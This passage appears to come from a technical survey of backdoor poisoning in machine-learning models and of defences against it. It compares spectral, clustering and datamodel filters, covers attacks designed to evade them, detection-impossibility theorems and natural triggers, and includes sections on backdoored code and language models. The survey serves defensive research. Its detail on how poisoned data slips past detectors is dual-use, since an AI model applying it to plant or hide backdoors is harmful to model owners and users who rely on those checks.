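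Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of those configurations, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. Losing 5.4% of the clean examples is a small loss for a defender who has reason to suspect poison, but the method also deletes examples from datasets that contain no poison. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot hide this collective influence without weakening the attack. But they treat the link between influence and their six features as an empirical prediction, and in their stress tests, attackers who knew the method got poisoned examples past it.

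## Whether poisoned examples always separate from clean ones

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend on latent separability, which Tran and colleagues thought attackers would find hard to avoid. They wrote that an attacker who wanted to escape detection would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that backpropagation (the procedure that calculates changes to the weights) never creates them. They had no theorem to support this, because Lemma 3.1 assumes that the two groups are already far apart. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes latent separability as an implicit assumption of backdoor defences that holds for a broad range of attacks but fails against attackers who know about the defence.

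### A small gap or a wide spread

A filter can miss poison because the poisoned and clean representations have nearly the same centre, or because the clean representations vary so much that they hide a real gap between the centres. Lemma 3.1 does not distinguish these cases, since it only compares the gap $\|\Delta\|$ with the spread $\sigma$. At $\eta$ = 3%, it requires a gap of about $14\sigma$.

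The difference matters because whitening can fix only the wide spread. If the poisoned examples vary in the same way as the clean ones, whitening with the clean covariance $\Sigma_D$ leaves a variance of

$$1+\eta(1-\eta)\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}\Delta$$

in the direction that separates the groups, and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The term $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}\Delta$ is the squared gap, measured in clean standard deviations. At $\eta$ = 3%, a gap of five standard deviations gives a variance of 1.73, which stands out. A gap of one gives 1.03, which is hard to tell from chance. So when SPECTRE finds poison that spectral signatures missed, natural variation was probably hiding a real gap. When SPECTRE misses it too, the gap itself is probably small, though a bad estimate of the clean covariance would have the same effect.

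The "pets" experiment by Tran and colleagues showed that their filter can work even when the clean examples in a class vary widely. They merged cats and dogs into one class, and the filter still removed every marked car. Attacks that had succeeded between 89.8% and 99.7% of the time succeeded at most 0.3% of the time after retraining.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Once cats and dogs share a label, training does less to make the network distinguish them, as Chen and colleagues suggested for their merged digits, so the representations may have spread out much less than the photographs did. Tran and colleagues assert that the variance increases, but for the merged class they report accuracies and leftover poisons, not the variance. SPECTRE's success with the 125 single-pixel poisons that spectral signatures missed is evidence to the contrary, because it shows that natural variation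 can hide poison even in an unmerged class.

### Hidden triggers

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tried spectral signatures on a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The poisoned images look like the target class, but their representations resemble those of images from another class that carry the trigger. The victim takes AlexNet, an older image network already trained on a large photo collection, and retrains only its last layer to distinguish the two classes. A classifier trained without the poisoned images was 98.7% accurate on images carrying the trigger. The poisoned classifier was 43.7% accurate on those images and still 98.2% accurate on clean ones.

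Each target class contained 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. Saha and colleagues told the filter which class to examine and had it remove the 135 images with the highest scores. Across ten pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. (They describe this as 135 out of 800 images, but the 800 are only the clean ones.)

Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones each time, so finding none in eight pairs is worse than chance. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class average than clean images usually are, measured along the direction in which the images varied most, and something other than the poison must have determined that direction. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images in their plots. Wide variation among the clean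 images would explain the counts at least as well. SPECTRE, which whitens the data, might have settled which explanation is right, but it did not exist yet.

The experiment is also not quite the counterexample that Tran and colleagues asked for. Their filter works because training amplifies the trigger in the representation, but here training changed only the last layer and left the layers that compute the representation as they were. The attack is still a practical problem, because people often retrain networks this way. When Saha and colleagues trained three layers from scratch, the attack became weaker. Accuracy on marked images was 64.6%, compared with 50.4% for a similar attack when only the last layer was trained.

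### Attacks designed to avoid separation

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained the victim's whole network from scratch, the setting Tran and colleagues had in mind. They found separation in all six existing attacks they ran on CIFAR-10. They then designed two attacks that make the network's prediction depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger, so that poisoned images keep representations close to clean ones.

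The study tested three familiar filters and a fourth, SCAn, which uses a statistical test to check whether the representations in a class form one group or two. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, except the clean-label attack, which used 150 images that already had the target label. The table gives the share of these images that each filter removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Success without defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
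|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Image-specific (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Image-specific (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| One source class only | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
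| New blended attack | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| New patch attack | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the older attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time, but the two new ones still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. No other filter reduced the success rate of either new attack below 62%.

For the older blended attack, spectral signatures found about half the poisoned images and SPECTRE found nearly all of them. A gap therefore existed between poisoned and clean images, but the spread of the clean ones had partly hidden it. For the new attacks, whitening did not help, which suggests that the gap itself had shrunk. The silhouette score, computed with knowledge of which images were poisoned, supports this. It was above 0.25 for all six older attacks, but 0.11 and 0.09 for the new ones.

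The new attacks altered 300 and 450 images in total, some of them correctly labelled, which could make the comparison unfair. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the older attacks with 300 altered images each, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison. They also trained each network with and without random image changes and reported whichever result favoured the filter.

Results on other data are less consistent. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the new ones. On German traffic signs, it removed none from the new attacks but also none from three of the four ordinary ones, so we can learn little about the new design from its failure there. Spectral signatures did better on the signs, removing 43.0% and 74.4% of the new poison, but it also removed 17.9% and 25.4% of the clean images.

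When Qi and colleagues strengthened the concealment in the blended attack, its success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. With 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, the filters began to work again, because the trigger became too regular a pattern for the network to ignore. Even in the main experiments, a linear classifier given the true labels could still find a difference between poisoned and clean examples, though a much smaller one than for the older attacks. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker limited to poisoning data could remove this difference completely. Their attacks made the spectral signature too faint for four existing filters to detect, but did not meet Tran and colleagues' stricter standard for an undetectable attack.

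### How defenders have replied

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, still treat latent separability as the basic difference between backdoored and clean models, but argue that it needs a better measure than clustering or distances. Their method determines whether a model has a backdoor, but does not identify which training examples to delete.

Defenders can also use methods that don't depend on poisoned examples separating from clean ones. Qi and colleagues tested several against their own attacks. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, cut the new patch attack's success rate to 2.2%, but the blended attack's only to 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the network using clean data, cut the rates to 19.5% and 9.5% respectively. It also lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 81%, which few owners would accept unless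 they strongly suspected poisoning.

A third possibility is that the filters examine the wrong singular vectors or representations. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested this on models that write short summaries of Python functions. From the poisoned examples, the models learned to summarise any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from disk. Earlier work on code had scored examples using the top ten singular vectors instead of only the first, and later authors copied the setting. Le and colleagues varied the number of vectors $k$ from 1 to 50, the share of data removed, and the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5). They tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks, all of which succeeded 100% of the time without a defence.

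The best $k$ depended on the poison share. The table gives the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Poison share $\eta$ | $k$ of 1, 2 or 3 | $k$ of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Le and colleagues conclude that a large $k$ suits small poison shares and a small $k$ suits large ones. Only the claim about small shares is well supported, because the 95% intervals at the two higher shares extend 6 to 12 points either way and overlap.

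The covariance of the mixture suggests why a large $k$ helps at 1%. Poison adds variance in proportion to $\eta(1-\eta)$, so a given gap between the means adds about nine times less variance at 1% than at 10%. The direction that exposes the poison then ranks below several directions of natural variation, and a filter that uses only the top few misses it. The filter also seems to have responded partly to one natural source of variation, the length of the code, and in opposite ways for the two models. The poisoned functions it missed were longer on average than those it caught when it used CodeBERT's representations, and shorter when it used CodeT5's.

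Better settings helped a lot in some cases. For one attack at 5%, the success rate was 100% with the usual setting and 4.3% with the best one. Le and colleagues write that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of nine cases, but their results show a lower success rate with another setting in only five. In one of those five, the best setting lowered the rate only from 100% to 99.0%.

These gains are also hard for a real defender to obtain. Le and colleagues chose the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. They looked for an easier way to choose settings and found that recall, the share of poison removed, was a poor guide. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, at 0.76, which makes sense if the backdoor depends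 on how much poison is left. However, a defender would already need to know which examples were poisoned to compute either number.

### Filters for language-model training data

Outliers are harder to look for in language models, because many of these models generate free text and have no small set of classes to search within. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) makes this objection to a filter that works only for text classification because it deletes words strongly correlated with a label.

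Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, replace the representation with the gradient, which describes how one training example would change the weights if the model learned from it. They take the gradient for the model's final layer as a matrix, compute its 16 largest singular values, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$. The score is the normalised entropy

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j\log p_j .$$

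The score is 0 if the example pushes the weights in a single direction and 1 if it pushes them equally in all sixteen directions. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from each one.

GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger and 10% poison. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 49.8% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry and CUBE, an older filter that clusters hidden states, both reduced this to zero in all sixteen combinations. CUBE's success means that poisoned examples were still largely separable from clean ones in the model's hidden states. GradSentry deleted less clean data than CUBE. On the WebQA dataset, a little over half of the examples GradSentry flagged were poisoned, compared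 with about a third for CUBE. A third filter, which clusters gradients, flagged almost no clean examples on WebQA and missed about 11% of the poison, but the attack success rate was still zero.

None of the four triggers was designed to prevent separation, so the comparison does not repeat Qi and colleagues' test. GradSentry also assumes that clean and poisoned examples separate, but in entropy instead of in the representation. It needs this assumption because it places its threshold in the valley between two peaks in the scores, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones.

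Simpler scores can separate the groups and still fail as filters. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in training data advertised as raising a model's benchmark scores. One filter deletes examples whose text has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability, and another deletes examples on which the fine-tuned model has a high loss. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison on one of three datasets and none on the others. The loss filter did worse. Loss separated the groups almost perfectly, but the poisoned examples had the lower losses, and the filter deletes examples with high losses. The probability that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

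Whether poisoned examples have high or low loss depends on what the model has already learned. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry ranked images by their loss under a classifier trained only on clean ones, so images with wrong labels had high losses. The BenchDoor filter ranked examples after two passes through the poisoned data, by which time the model had learned the backdoor and the poisoned examples had low losses. But deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not reliably remove poison either. When Qi and colleagues tried a defence that isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, 4.2% of the isolated images were poisoned in the ordinary patch attack, and none were in either of the new attacks.

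## The argument that a backdoor is a feature like any other

Qi and colleagues defeated four filters, which leaves open whether a better one could catch every attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no such filter can exist. They treat a trigger as one more feature of the data, so a defender can't distinguish the trigger from the existing features without assumptions about what clean data look like. Mądry, a member of the group, had helped develop spectral signatures.

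### Two identical datasets

A collection of labelled animal photographs might include a few hundred cats wearing hats and no other animal wearing one. Owners may have dressed up their cats and posted the pictures, or an attacker may have pasted hats onto ordinary cat pictures and left the label "cat" in place. Suppose the files are identical bit for bit in both cases. Either way, a network trained on them learns that a hat is a clue to "cat", and anyone who knows this can put a hat on a dog to make the network more likely to label it a cat.

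A detector's only input is the files, so it has to treat both cases alike. If it flags the hat pictures with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $q$ when the owners supplied the hats, and with probability $1-q$ when the attacker did. The two error probabilities average one half for any $q$, the same as tossing a coin. More computing power can't lower this average, so the defender needs information from outside the files, such as how often cats wear hats in pictures from a trusted source.

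Khaddaj and colleagues tried the attacker's version on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They rendered hats with graphics software and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network's answer towards "cat". The hats looked only roughly realistic, but more careful editing could probably hide the change from a person.

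Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a method for searching large image collections for objects that could serve as triggers.

One could reply that the origin of the hats doesn't matter, since the network has the same weakness either way and deleting the pictures would remove it in both cases. Khaddaj and colleagues accept something close to this. But accepting this view changes the defender's task from finding an attacker's work to finding features that the network relies on heavily. Every dataset has such features, and many of them are useful.

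### What each family of defences assumes

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every defence that works must make at least one. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions and, for each, describe an attack or a kind of data that violates it.

- Filters such as SPECTRE assume latent separability, which Qi and colleagues' attacks violate.
- Methods that reconstruct the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, assume that it is small or has some particular structure. A hat can be large and still look innocent.
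- A defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), assumes that poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this, because a marked picture of a bird still teaches the network about birds.
- Methods that give a certificate (a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are altered) assume that the features a model needs each occur in more examples than the attacker controls. Real datasets have many useful features that occur only a few times, so these methods can certify only small amounts of poison without losing much accuracy.

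### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They prefer this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and they see no reason for a defence to pick out the weaker one.

#### How to measure strength

A feature here is any function $\phi$ that gives each input a 1 or a 0, for instance "has cat ears". The trigger rule is therefore a feature too. The support $\Phi(S)$ is the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the feature.

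To measure how much a feature matters, train many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set. Let $f(z;S')$ be the margin of such a model on an example $z$, meaning its score for $z$'s given label minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's output function is the average margin on examples with the feature, for models trained on exactly $k$ other examples that have it:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z\notin S'\big]\Big].$$

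The strength of a feature $\phi$ is the gain from one more example that contains it, $s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one extra photograph of it helps the model a lot with that breed. Grass is a weak feature because another photograph containing it barely changes the model's performance.

Suppose there are $p$ poisoned examples and each model trains on a share $\lambda$ of the data, which includes about $\lambda p$ of them. The assumption is that at $k = \lambda p$, the backdoor's strength exceeds that of every other feature with a support of size $p$ by at least some $\delta > 0$.

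The argument for this is that, in a successful attack, $g(0)$ is low because a model trained without poison does not respond to the trigger, and $g(p)$ is high because a model trained on all the poison does. The total rise is the sum of $p$ steps, so at least one step must be large. This shows only that the backdoor is strong somewhere between 0 and $p$, but the assumption requires it to be strong at $\lambda p$.

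#### From 100,000 models to a list of suspects

For each experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small ResNets on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the data. This took about a day on 16 graphics processors. For every example $z$, they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin on $z$ from which examples were in the subset. Its weight $w_{zj}$ estimates how much including example $j$ raises the margin on $z$.

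With these weights, they can estimate the strength of any feature without training more models:

$$s_\phi(\lambda p) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in\Phi} w_{zj} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin\Phi} w_{zj}\Big).$$

The first inner term is the average influence on $z$ of the examples that share the feature, and the second is the average influence of all the others. Poisoned examples should have a positive influence on one another, since training on each one strengthens the network's response to the trigger they share. The defender therefore looks for the set of $p$ examples that maximises this expression.

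Lemma 2 guarantees that the poisoned examples are the unique best set if $\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\rho}\,n^{1/4}$, where $\rho$ bounds the datamodels' mean squared error and $C$ is an unspecified constant. This condition is demanding because the definition allows any set of $p$ examples to be the support of some feature, including the true poisoned set with one example swapped for a clean one. That set is weaker than the true one by only about a fraction $2/p$, which is under 0.3% for 750 poisons. $\delta$ can be no larger than this gap, and the datamodels must be accurate enough to detect it. Khaddaj and colleagues show that their estimates closely track the measured strengths, but they don't check whether the inequality holds. In practice, a defender would be satisfied with finding all but a few of the poisons.

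The search is also difficult because finding the best set is NP-hard in general, a commercial solver needed several days per dataset, and the defender doesn't know $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore approximate the best set. For each of ten set sizes from 10 to 5,120, they start with 1,000 random sets and, in each one, repeatedly make the swap that most improves the total until no swap helps. An example scores highly if it ends up in many of the final sets, with smaller sets counting for more. They delete the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

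#### How well it works

The table gives attack success rates for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. A and B are different triggers. The plain clean-label attacks add a trigger without first making the image harder to learn from. For the clean-label attacks, the poison ratio is presumably a share of the target class, which is 10% of the data.

| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
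|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label A | 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label A | 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label B | 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label B | 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
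| Plain clean-label | 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Plain clean-label | 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method kept every attack's success rate below 4%, but it reduced clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better on six of the eight attacks and reduced accuracy by less than one point. It did clearly worse only against the plain clean-label attacks, so the weakness that Khaddaj and colleagues predicted for it appeared in only two of the four clean-label experiments. SPECTRE's poor results are harder to explain. Khaddaj and colleagues ran the code that Hayase and colleagues had published, yet SPECTRE barely reduced the first attack's success rate, whereas Hayase and colleagues had usually reported success rates near zero.

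#### When the assumption fails

To test their assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisons to estimate how strongly each training example responds to the backdoor feature. They then calculated how often a random poisoned example scored above a random clean one. This happened at least 97% of the time in seven of the eight experiments, but only 60.9% of the time in the eighth, which used trigger A at 5%. Random scores would give 50%.

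The defence failed in that experiment because the networks had fully learned the trigger. With 5% of 50,000 images poisoned, a random half contains about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough that one more added nothing, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images per subset, the figure rose to 99.3%. But they found the cause by plotting the backdoor's strength, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes, training 100,000 models for each. None of the eight attacks was designed to evade the method, and an attacker who knew about it might add extra poisoned images to cause this failure deliberately.

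The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor. The defender then deletes examples of, say, a rare dog breed and keeps the poisoned ones. Since every dataset has a strongest feature, the method also removes 10% of a clean dataset, so the defender cannot use it to tell whether an attack took place.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Khaddaj and colleagues support their impossibility claim with examples and an informal argument, whereas Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove a theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). Garg co-wrote both this paper and *BadNets*.

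In this model, a fair coin decides where the $N$ training samples come from. If it lands heads, they all come from a clean distribution $P_0$; if it lands tails, each comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\eta$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The detector has to guess how the coin landed. A detector has error $\alpha$ if it is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ for every pair $(P_0, P_b)$ on an agreed list. Such a detector is universal because it must work without knowing which attack it faces.

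An ordinary detector has the trained model and a limited number of clean samples. Pichler and colleagues also consider detectors that are given more: the training data, the exact $P_0$, or both $P_0$ and $P_b$. Extra information can't make detection harder, so anything impossible for these detectors is also impossible for the ordinary one.

A detector that knows both distributions can compare how likely the data are under each. Even this detector fails if $P_b$ is almost the same as $P_0$, so the list of allowed pairs must exclude such cases. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$ between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so when $\beta$ is small, clean and poisoned samples hardly overlap and detection should be easy.

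#### Why a universal detector fails

The theorem concerns a detector that knows $P_0$ but not $P_b$. If the set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible samples is infinite, the detector's worst-case error is one half for any $N$, the same as guessing.

The proof uses an attacker with a secret list. Let clean samples be uniform over $K$ possible values. The attacker picks $M = \beta K$ values at random and takes every poisoned sample from that list. A defender who had the list would quickly notice that far too many samples were on it. Without it, the only clue is that the attacker's samples repeat sooner, because they come from a smaller set. As in the birthday problem, repeats stay rare until $N$ is close to $\sqrt{M}$. Before that, both datasets look like $N$ different values chosen at random. The resulting bound is

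$$\alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{-N^2}{M-N}\right),$$

which approaches one half as $K$ and $M$ grow. The poison share $\eta$ does not appear, so the bound holds even when the attacker supplies the whole training set.

If $\mathcal{X}$ is finite, the detector needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + \big(\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1\big)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

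training samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives $256^{3072} \approx 10^{7398}$ possible images. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the square root dominates, and $N$ must be at least about $10^{3697}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even for MNIST reduced to pure black and white, the requirement is $10^{116}$. Among the datasets that Pichler and colleagues list, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, comes within reach, with a minimum of about 60 samples.

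Meeting the minimum does not guarantee that a detector exists. Pichler and colleagues prove separately that one does exist whenever

$$\alpha > 2|\mathcal{X}|\exp\!\left(\frac{-2N\eta^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\right).$$

For Iris at $\eta$ = 5%, this needs nearly $2\times 10^{16}$ samples. The two results leave everything between 60 and that number undecided.

#### What the theorem excludes

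The theorem rules out a single detector that beats guessing for every clean distribution and every sufficiently distant attack, but it leaves open the possibility of a detector for photographs. The clean data in the proof are uniform over all possible values, which for images means random static, and real photographs are a tiny, highly structured part of that space. The proof's attacker is also odd. Because the definition never requires $P_b$ to make the model misbehave, a training set with too few distinct samples counts as backdoored even if no trigger exists.

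Pichler and colleagues give one small example in which the attack does damage. The clean data form two clouds of points in a plane, labelled 1 and −1. The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto a fixed direction, and tests whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of about half of 150 points and shifts those points so that their projections look the same as before. The classifier's boundary moves, but the test does not detect the attack (p = 0.24). This shows the danger of a fixed detector that the attacker can study, though another test could catch this attack.

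Pichler and colleagues also connect the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether data come from the same distribution as a clean sample. They prove that this task is PAC learnable for a given list of allowed pairs of distributions exactly when a detector with the training data and enough clean samples can get arbitrarily close to the error of one that knows both distributions. For such a list, a defender who doesn't know the attack can do almost as well as one who does. Detection becomes impossible when the list allows too many possible attacks.

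A shorter list of possible attacks can make detection easy. Suppose a defender knows that cats in hats make up 1 in 10,000 clean images, so a training set of 50,000 should contain about five. An attacker with $\eta$ = 1% adds about 500. The chance of finding 250 or more in clean data is below $10^{-300}$, so the defender could check an enormous list of candidate features without expecting a false alarm. But the list must include the right feature, and an excess of hats may only mean that the pictures came from a site for costumed pets.

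The same limit applies to runtime detection. When $\mathcal{X}$ is infinite, a universal runtime detector's worst-case error is at least the smaller of the probability that it is given a clean input to a clean model and the probability that it is given a triggered input to a backdoored one. These limits hold however much computing power the detector has, whereas the undetectability defined in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) holds only against efficient algorithms.

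### Trigger-like weaknesses in clean models

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and do not report false alarms on clean ones. This matters because clean models often have weaknesses that look like backdoors.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models. Forty classify images, 14 process text and two analyse software. For each of 20 published backdoor attacks, they looked for a trigger of the same form that already worked on the clean models. For the image models, they optimised a candidate trigger until it produced the target label, and accepted it only if it changed the image no more than the published attack did.

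Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, meaning ones that nobody had planted, with at least one in every model they tested. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network give the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's rating of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative.

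On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average success rate was 88.3% for patch triggers and 95.5% for faint changes across the whole image, but only 31.5% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image. The highest average, 99.95%, came from replacing half of the image with part of another. Such a large change hardly counts as a hidden weakness, because a person might also change their answer if half of the image showed an aeroplane.

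The training data seem to be the main reason these triggers work. Tao and colleagues built triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, though one kind worked only about half the time on three of the five. This fits the claim that triggers and ordinary features are alike, since models trained on the same images pick up the same exploitable patterns.

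Tao and colleagues say natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. But the attacker can't choose what a natural backdoor's trigger looks like, as Gao and colleagues noted of universal adversarial patches. To find a trigger, the attacker also needs some sample images and either the trained model or a similar one, because the triggers transfer well between models.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

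Researchers disagree about whether a defender should try to separate planted backdoors from features the model learned naturally. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without regard to its origin. The remedy they favour also ignores origin, generating triggers and retraining the model to resist them. On one CIFAR-10 model, this cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. It had no effect on triggers that replace half of the image.

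An overlapping team, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), had earlier argued in *EX-RAY* that a backdoor's origin matters. They point out that a model trained to distinguish two similar birds will always have a natural backdoor between them. A small patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made one clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. Liu and colleagues don't blame the people who trained such a model, and they recommend using it with care. They consider a model with a planted backdoor malicious and think nobody should use it.

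Scanners that search for small working triggers can't tell planted backdoors from natural ones. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Some of those models classified road signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling the symbol worked as a trigger. The planted triggers covered up to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues had a scanner called ABS search for triggers of that size, it raised more than 400 false alarms.

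Their solution, EX-RAY, explicitly assumes that a planted trigger uses features other than those that normally distinguish the two classes. Using a few clean examples of each class, it first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the classes, meaning that copying these neurons' activations from either class to the other swaps the network's answers. It then finds the neurons that distinguish clean images from the same images with the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

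Adding EX-RAY to ABS removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. This trade-off is useful when most models are clean. But EX-RAY classifies a feature by its kind and has no access to its history, so if an attacker plants a junco's beak as the trigger for "junco", the trigger should pass as natural.

A defender who controls the training data can make a more direct comparison. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority tests a company that trains models for customers. The authority chooses the data and the architecture, so it can build its own pool of reference models and compare the delivered model with them, without knowing the backdoor in advance. The method can't be used on services that rely on the company's private data, because the authority can't build the pool without it. The researchers also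 tried an attack designed to evade their detector, and acknowledge that someone may find a better one.

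## The view that the learning problem decides whether poisoning works

Theorists who study detection assume the attack has succeeded and ask whether anyone can find it. Others ask when poisoning can plant a backdoor at all. Their answer depends on the learning problem, meaning the functions the learner can choose from, the ordinary data, and the triggers available to the attacker. For some problems the learner can always fit a backdoor alongside the ordinary task, and for a few it never can.

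### The attack as a formal problem

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study problems with two labels, −1 and 1. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a function $h^*$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ gives every input its true label. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which treats every label in the training set as correct and returns a function in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes as few mistakes as possible on that set.

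The attacker knows $h^*$ and $\mathcal{D}$, and chooses a target label $t$ and a trigger $T$ from an agreed set. The trigger must leave the true label of ordinary inputs unchanged, so painting a speed-limit sign over a stop sign doesn't count. The attacker draws $m$ random inputs whose true label is not $t$, applies the trigger, labels them $t$ and adds them to the clean examples. This is dirty-label poison. For an error level $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

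- Some function in $\mathcal{H}$ fits all the clean and poisoned examples without a mistake.
- However many clean examples there are, the learner returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a function $\hat h$ with

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; h^*(x)\neq t\big] \ge 1-\alpha .$$

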